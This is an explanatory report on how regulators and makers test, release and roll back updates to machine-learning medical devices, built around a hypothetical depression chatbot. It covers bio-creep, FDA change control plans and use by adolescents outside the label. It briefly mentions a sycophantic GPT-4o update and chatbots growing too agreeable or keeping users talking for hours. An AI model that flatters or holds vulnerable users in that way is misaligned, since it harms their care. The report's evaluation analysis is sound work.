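A maker may allow each update to be slightly worse than the last, because a test can never prove that two versions are exactly equal. If every update loses 4% of the previous version's sensitivity, ten updates leave about 66% of the original (0.96^10). A sensitivity of 90% would fall to about 60%, although no single update lost more than 3.6 percentage points. The filter that Daouk and colleagues built for kidney images allows a 5% loss each time.

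*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. In its simulations, a new version was acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than 5 percentage points below the comparison version's and at least one was higher. One simulated maker proposed updates that each lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, switching which measure fell each time. Every update met the rule when compared with the last approved version, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower.

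The table shows the final sensitivity in this simulation and in another, where the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between worsening and improving.

| Comparison version | Steady decline (original 78.8%) | Improvement, then ups and downs (original 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |

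Comparing each proposed update only with the last version allowed the steady decline. Comparing it only with the original prevented the decline, but in the second simulation the maker could lose most of the gains from earlier updates. The policy that compared each proposed update with every approved version did well in both simulations.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends testing a changed device against both the original and the last modified version. This is safer than using either alone, but it can still miss a slow loss of earlier gains. Suppose an update raises sensitivity from 80% to 90%, and the next three lower it to 87%, 84% and 81%. If the test allows a drop of up to 5 points, every update passes, because each is within 3 points of the version before it and still better than the original. Comparing each update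 with all approved versions would lead to rejecting the one at 84%, because it is 6 points below the best.

Stricter approval also delays good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were each 4 points better than the current version, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the strict policy and 79.0% when the maker released every update. The strict policy would therefore lower average sensitivity for a maker that rarely proposes bad updates.

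More seriously, the strict policy can fail when conditions change. In one simulation, where the proposals were worse on average but looked better at certain times, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original version. A disease surge could cause the same failure if a version that does well during the surge does badly afterwards. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that earlier methods of controlling such errors assume that the data distribution stays the same.

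Feng and colleagues point out in their review of clinical AI quality improvement that a changing model guaranteed to beat the original on average over several years could still do worse for some groups of patients or at some points in time. The chatbot maker's approval rule would therefore need to require a minimum level of performance for adults separately, and ideally for adults under 26 and other groups that an update might affect differently.

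### Testing many versions on the same patients

Good test data are expensive because a clinician has to assess each user, so a maker will want to reuse the same test set. But if the maker tests 20 versions that are no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming independent results. The risk grows if developers use the results to design the next version, because they can gradually fit the model to the quirks of the users in the test set.

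*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) proposes telling developers only whether a version passed. Even that result can influence which version they build next. With four updates, they might test any of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 versions, though they will test only four. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among the 15 leaves 0.33% for each test, which is so strict that many good updates would fail.

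The researchers' methods avoid some of this waste by moving a version's share of the permitted error to later tests when that version passes. The methods also account for the dependence between test results, since successive versions are usually very similar. In the team's experiments, the methods controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

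For the chatbot, a separate team could hold the adult test set and tell the developers only whether each version passed. The developers would learn less about why a version failed, but they could use a different set of patients to investigate.

### Running the new version in the background

A test set cannot reveal every problem that occurs in practice, so a maker or hospital may also run the new version in a silent trial, where it does not affect patients' care. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists uses for such trials, including measuring performance at a particular site, choosing thresholds and checking that the system fits how staff work.

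A silent trial of an update can be quite efficient, because clinicians need to assess only the people about whom the two versions disagree. In an invented trial with 2,000 adults, the chatbot's versions disagree about 60:

| | Number of adults | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new version refers them | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Only the old version refers them | 20 | 12 | 8 |

In this trial, the new version finds 10 depressed adults whom the old one missed, but misses 12 whom the old one found. It also adds 30 false alarms and removes 8, so it is worse on both counts. Assessing the other 1,940 adults, on whom the versions agree, would not change this comparison. It would only help find depressed people whom both versions miss. The clinicians should not know which version referred each person, since this could influence their diagnosis.

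The choice of which outcome to record can also distort the result. *The silent trial* describes a test of a model for blocked, swollen kidneys. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery, but they acknowledge that surgery also depends on patients' preferences and surgeons' judgement. Similarly, the chatbot's maker should not count a user as depressed just because she accepted a referral.

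There is little agreement on how to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials among 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025, and no formal guidelines for conducting them in healthcare. The trials varied widely in their terminology, descriptions and purposes.

A therapy chatbot is also harder to test silently than an X-ray model. The new version can score each conversation and draft a reply to each message, but the user sees and answers only the old version's replies. The maker could learn whether the new version recognises a warning sign, but would have to let some people use it to learn whether it becomes too agreeable over a long conversation or keeps the user talking for hours.

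### Releasing the update in stages

A staged release limits how many people a bad update can affect. The maker might give the new version to 5% of the chatbot's 2,000 adult users, then 25%, and then everyone. It should choose the early users at random and keep the rest on the old version for comparison. If it let clinics volunteer instead, a difference in results might come from the clinics' patients rather than the update.

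Small rollout stages can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If none of the first 100 users has a serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. With 500 users and no harms, the upper limit is about 0.6%. A maker that moves to the next stage after a few days without reported problems may have learned very little, especially about a condition like depression, which can take weeks to improve. Early users' approval can also mislead, as it did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

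The maker should decide before the release which results would make it stop the update, because it will be tempted to explain away bad results afterwards. Pausing an update should also require weaker evidence than approving one. Suppose 500 adults use each version and 50 in each group are depressed. The old version misses 5 of its 50 and the new one misses 12. This difference would not be significant at the 5% level in a standard statistical test, but pausing would do little harm, and continuing could leave many more depressed adults without a referral.

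Repeated checks of an update, like weekly tests of the inputs, make a false alarm more likely, and a false alarm could stop a good update. Group-sequential tests, which Feng, Emerson and Simon used in their approval policies, address this by dividing the permitted error among a planned number of checks.

One possible set of rules for the chatbot would be:

| What the maker finds | What it does |
|---|---|
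| A death or serious injury that the new version may have contributed to | Moves users back to the old version while it investigates |
| Possibly more missed cases among adults, but small numbers | Stops adding users and collects more diagnoses |
| Clearly worse results for adults than with any approved version | Withdraws the update |
| Worse results with both versions at the same time | Looks for another cause, such as a surge or a change by the supplier |

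Without a group still using the old version, the maker could not recognise the last situation and might withdraw an update that had not caused the problem. These rules are only an illustration, and none of the studies above tested them on a real device.

Who applies the rules also matters. Feng and colleagues note in their review that a maker has a conflict of interest when it monitors its own product, but that a single hospital lacks data from other sites. They expect hospitals and makers to share the work, and argue that an independent body should do the monitoring. A chatbot that patients use at home may have no hospital team to notice when a new version is worse.

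### Returning to an earlier version

The FDA's guidance says a maker should record a failed test and should not release the change if it cannot resolve the failure. For updates already in use, one of the guidance's questions is whether the maker has criteria or a plan for restoring an earlier version.

To restore an earlier version of a chatbot, the maker needs the old parameters, the instructions, thresholds and software that went with them, and access to the same underlying language model. If a supplier has retired that model, the old chatbot may no longer be usable. The maker should therefore practise restoring the old version before releasing an update, and measure how long it takes.

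Clear version numbers are essential for withdrawing an update, but published studies often omit them. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 131 studies of devices that analyse eye images, and only 35 (27%) reported the model's version. A hospital that wanted to return to the version with the best published results might not be able to identify it.

If adults' results have declined over several updates, the maker may need to go back more than one version. Conditions may have changed since the older version was current, and restoring it could also bring back a temporary correction for a disease surge. The maker can check for both problems by running the old version on recent adult users before switching back.

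In the first update of the invented example, restoring the old version would raise accuracy from 80% to 85% for adults but lower it from 92% to 57% for adolescents. The maker should choose the version for adults based on the adult result. But if it knows that adolescents are using the chatbot, it should not return them to a version that is wrong 43% of the time. It could instead stop offering them assessments and direct them to other help.

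Restoring the old version does not undo advice that users have already received. If the withdrawn version failed to refer some depressed adults, the maker could rerun the conversations through the old version and contact the users it would have referred. In its guidance, the FDA raises a similar possibility for updates by asking whether makers will rerun earlier patient data and report clinically important differences. The maker should also mark every record collected while the faulty version was in use, so that it can keep suspect diagnoses and ratings out of the next update's training data.

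## What do regulators require when use spreads beyond the label?

In the United States, federal law lets clinicians prescribe a legally marketed device for patients outside its label, and they answer for that decision under malpractice law. The maker needs the FDA's authorisation for each use it intends, so it may not advertise the depression chatbot for a 16-year-old, even though a doctor may prescribe it to her.

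A dispute about out-of-label use may therefore depend on what the maker intended. The FDA's briefing paper for the November 2025 meeting defines intended use as the objective intent of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. The agency can infer that intent from what they say, how the product is designed, or how they distribute it. An advertisement showing teenagers would be strong evidence that the maker intended teenagers to use the product, and a feature for coping with school exams might be too.

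Under the federal regulation on intended use, the FDA does not treat a maker as intending a new use solely because the maker knows that healthcare providers prescribe or use its device that way. The regulation does not mention patients who borrow someone else's account, so it is less clear how this protection applies to the 16-year-old using her parent's phone.

The regulation does not mention training data either. If the maker trained on all users' conversations without knowing their ages, the FDA would have little evidence that it meant to treat adolescents. The FDA could cite the design choice as evidence if the maker picked out adolescents' conversations and tuned the chatbot to suit them. Keeping those conversations only to measure how often the chatbot fails adolescents would probably be easier to defend.

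The maker must also report certain adverse events and product problems to the FDA. Hospitals and other facilities that use devices have a similar duty, but reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians, patients and families. No facility supervises a chatbot that people use at home, and a teenager who uses it secretly is unlikely to report a harm. The FDA may therefore learn of the harm only if the maker notices it.

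### When an update needs permission

The maker may need the FDA's permission to release a version trained on adolescents' data, even if it never meant the chatbot for adolescents. The rule depends on how the FDA authorised the device. Many low- and moderate-risk devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires them to be substantially equivalent to an existing device. Their makers need a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. For high-risk devices, any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission. Makers must document smaller changes, and makers of high-risk devices must also report them periodically to the FDA.

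These rules depend on how an update changes the device, regardless of who supplied the data. In the irritability example, the retrained chatbot referred every irritable adult to a clinician, a change that would be hard to call insignificant even though every adolescent record was correct. But the maker is the first to judge whether an update needs a new submission, and if it checked only overall accuracy, it could wrongly conclude that none was needed.

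A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker get permission for several future updates at once. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the reissued guidance also covers when a change still requires a new submission.

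### The three parts of a plan

Suppose the chatbot's maker wants to retrain it yearly on adults' conversations so that it misses fewer cases of depression. A plan that follows the FDA's December 2024 text would have three parts.

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve, such as raising sensitivity from 85% to 90% without adding false alarms. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. "Improve the chatbot with new data" would be too vague.
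2. **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. This includes whose data it will accept, how it will establish the correct diagnosis, what will trigger retraining, and what score the new version must reach. The maker also has to check that the update has not damaged anything it was supposed to leave alone.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker compares the original device with a version that includes each change separately, and weighs the benefits and risks, including unintended bias. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

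The last step matters because two changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. In an invented example, the chatbot estimates that irritable adults have a 20% chance of depression, and it refers anyone at 25% or above. Retraining would raise the estimate for these adults to 23%, and a separate change would lower the threshold to 22%. With either change alone, the chatbot would still refer none of them, but with both it would refer them all.

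The maker can design its own plan, but it must follow the plan once the FDA has authorised it. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model for a group of patients named in the plan. It needs a new submission because it checks the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The chatbot's maker would also need a new submission if its plan specified diagnoses by clinicians and the maker used symptom questionnaires instead. A maker that departs from its plan will generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

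The FDA expects most changes to a plan to require a new submission, so a manufacturer that finds adolescents among its users would probably need one before adding their data to the plan.

Another company may seek clearance by showing that its own chatbot is equivalent to this one. The law requires it to use the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan as the comparison. Without this rule, a gradual decline in one device could lower the standard for the next. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

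### Can a plan add a new age group?

A plan almost certainly could not extend the depression chatbot to adolescents. By law, every change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also says changes should generally stay within the device's indications for use, because it would find most changes to the indications difficult to assess in advance. It allows for exceptions, but the one it describes is specifying use with an additional device or component, which is a much smaller change than treating a new age group.

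It is less certain whether the maker could train on adolescents' data while keeping an adults-only label. The FDA's list of suitable changes includes retraining on new data from "within the intended use population". The 16-year-old's conversations would fall outside that population, but the list is not exhaustive.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is close to this case. The maker of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers wants to release a modified model that "uses data from a patient population" outside the intended one. The FDA concludes that the modified model needs a new submission because the maker's plan did not include the change. The wording could mean either that the maker trained the model on those patients' data or that the model would analyse their images. The FDA also does not say whether it would have accepted the change if the plan had included it. A maker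 that included adolescents' conversations in training under a plan for adults would still be taking a considerable legal risk.

Makers can plan changes more freely for patients the label already covers. The chatbot's maker could plan to improve its results for adults aged 22 to 25 once it had enough data from them, but it would have to name this change in advance. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of an ultrasound device authorised for adults and children retrains the model and wants to claim better performance in some of the children. The maker needs a new submission because its plan did not mention that change.

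The FDA also gives age as an example of an input that a plan might add. The maker could therefore plan to add this protection against pooling, although it would not work for adolescents who use their parents' accounts. Adding age would not authorise the chatbot to treat adolescents.

### Automatic updates and outbreaks

The FDA says it will consider plans in which software installs updates without human review, but it notes that such updates add complexity and encourages makers to discuss them with the agency first. It also suggests limiting what an automatic update may change. In its briefing paper on mental health devices, the FDA adds that it would look at how the maker tracks performance and tells users about automatic changes.

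These boundaries should limit both the change in each update and the total change from the original version, because small automatic changes can add up. The maker could require human review for any larger correction that adults need.

A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals if it describes the local conditions that justify them. In the FDA's ventilator example, the maker installs the retrained model only at the relevant sites and tells users how the model accounts for "local experience and prevalence". This suggests a plan could include a correction for hospitals affected by an outbreak. The maker would need to specify how it would measure prevalence and should say when the correction would end.

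Retraining for a new disease would be much harder to plan because, before the disease appears, the maker cannot say which signs will change meaning or how it will test the new version. The maker would probably need to file a new submission, or it might have to switch the device off while it collected data.

### What the FDA's advisers recommended

The Digital Health Advisory Committee has discussed generative AI devices at two meetings. At the November 2024 meeting, members recommended comparing each site's data with the training data, using automated checks for drift, and considering an interim release before large-scale use. They thought a maker's first submission should include a proposal for monitoring the device after release, especially if little is known about its foundation model. They also called PCCPs a useful framework for monitoring.

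The committee proposed that makers define performance measures for each subgroup of the intended population. This would help protect young adults from a bad update, but a maker could follow the advice completely without ever checking how its product performs for 16-year-olds, who are outside that population. The committee also recommended monitoring how people actually use a product, which would be more likely to reveal these younger users.

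At the November 2025 meeting on the depression chatbot, the committee said it was important to prevent the device's function from shifting away from its intended use. It also wanted the prescriber to have information about the patient's use. This might help a doctor learn that someone else was using a patient's account, for example if the patient said he had stopped using the chatbot but the records showed a conversation every evening.

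When the FDA asked about users aged 21 and under, the committee advised developing the device specifically for each age group. It thought the chatbot might need different functions at different developmental stages. It also recommended large, well-controlled trials run by specialists, input from child psychiatrists, and specialised training for prescribers. An adult chatbot retrained on messages from adolescents who happened to use it would meet none of these conditions.

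The committee also saw possible benefits for young people who cannot see a therapist because of stigma or their parents' resistance. These may be the same people who secretly use a device meant for adults. Blocking them would protect them from a chatbot nobody has tested on people their age, but some would probably turn to a general-purpose chatbot instead. The maker should therefore direct them to other help when it blocks them.

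### Which documents are binding?

Only some of these documents create legal duties.

| Document | Legal status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding | Keeps changes under a plan within the intended use |
| FDA regulations | Binding | Define intended use and set out which changes need a submission |
| PCCP guidance | Final but non-binding | Recommends staying within the indications for use in most cases |
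| Guidance on managing AI devices over their life cycle | Published as a draft in January 2025, non-binding | Recommends how to manage and document a device |
| Advisory committee summaries | Advice to the FDA | Favour a device developed for each age group |
| Request for public comment | Questions only | Asks how people monitor devices in practice |

Even when guidance is final, a maker can use another approach that satisfies the law. It does not have the same freedom with its own plan, because the plan becomes part of the device's authorisation.

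The FDA's plans for monitoring are less settled than its rules on PCCPs. According to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the agency moved from the idea of a new regulatory pathway for adaptive algorithms towards detailed recommendations for a device's whole life. The draft life-cycle guidance is part of this later approach. It was still a draft in July 2025, when Nichols (2025) described it in *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's *Recent Final Guidance Documents* does not list it among those issued between 18 August and 3 December 2025.

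In September 2025 the FDA asked companies, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use. *Request For Public Comment* (2025) includes questions about what should trigger a closer evaluation, how to respond when performance falls, and how to use outcomes and user feedback in updates. None of the questions is specifically about patients outside the labelled population. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and the FDA said the request proposed no change in policy.

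The FDA also announced a pilot called TEMPO in December 2025. For selected digital health devices, including some for behavioural health, the agency may choose not to enforce some requirements, such as authorisation before sale, while makers collect data on how patients fare. The pilot could help patients get useful devices sooner, but it makes reliable information about users more important. If adolescents used an adult device during the pilot, their results could distort both the evidence for adults and the data available for training.

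### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act deals with feedback loops more directly than the FDA's guidance does. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their makers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must mitigate any loops that remain. These requirements did not yet apply to medical devices in October 2026.

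Article 15 fits the earlier example in which clinicians accepted the device's false alarms and the maker trained the next version on their diagnoses. It does not fit the irritability example, because the adolescents' records were correct and the chatbot had not influenced them. Article 10 of the Act is more relevant there, since it requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, including for the people on whom the maker intends it to be used.

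It is also unclear which updates count as continued learning. A model that changes after every conversation plainly qualifies, but a maker might argue that a model it retrains and tests once a year does not. Article 43 of the Act contains its own version of a change plan. If the maker of a continually learning system specified a change at the first assessment, that change does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment.

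In Great Britain, stronger rules on monitoring medical devices took effect in June 2025. They require makers to collect and assess information about devices in use, whether or not the devices contain AI. In 2023, the British regulator, the FDA and Health Canada published principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), but they are not binding. A British maker could therefore be required to monitor its chatbot but have no specific rule on whether it may train the chatbot on adolescents' conversations.

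### Should makers have stricter monitoring duties?

The main argument for stricter duties is that tests before release cannot show who will use a device later. The FDA acknowledges that many AI devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. An adult using the chatbot also has no practical way to find out whether an update was trained on data from adolescents, and often only the maker could investigate.

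A maker may also have reasons not to look for out-of-label users. If it discovers that adolescents are using its adult device, it may have to warn prescribers, remove data or delay an update. It may also worry that the FDA will treat its knowledge as evidence of intent. A duty that applied only to makers who knew about out-of-label users would add another reason not to look.

The strongest objection is the clinician time needed, particularly for measuring accuracy. Suppose a regulator required the maker to estimate the chatbot's sensitivity from 100 depressed adolescents. If adolescents are 4% of users and 10% of them are depressed, clinicians would have to assess about 25,000 randomly chosen users to find those 100. At half an hour each, this would take 12,500 hours. If the maker could identify which users are adolescents, clinicians would need to assess only about 1,000 people, or 500 hours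 of work. But the maker has only 80 adolescents among its 2,000 users, so it couldn't find 100 depressed ones unless many more adolescents joined.

Age checks to identify adolescents can be intrusive, and some adults would stop using a therapy chatbot that asked for identification. A large company could spread the expense of these checks over many products, but a small one might decide not to update its device at all. Adults would then lose improvements unrelated to adolescents. The FDA presents PCCPs as a way to reduce the burden on makers, and demanding too much monitoring in return could make them less attractive.

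These objections are much weaker against a narrower duty. A regulator could require makers that train on data from use to ask a sample of account holders who uses the device, record where each training example came from, and compare every new version with earlier ones on the same labelled patients. This would protect adults without requiring hundreds of diagnoses in adolescents. The comparison would still need adult diagnoses, but makers should already be collecting those to show that their updates work.

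A locked device would not need the same checks on its training data, but it would still be worth asking who uses it, because it could work poorly for adolescents. The FDA could make it easier for makers to ask by stating that it will not treat age checks, or adolescents' data kept only for evaluation, as evidence that a maker intends its device for adolescents.
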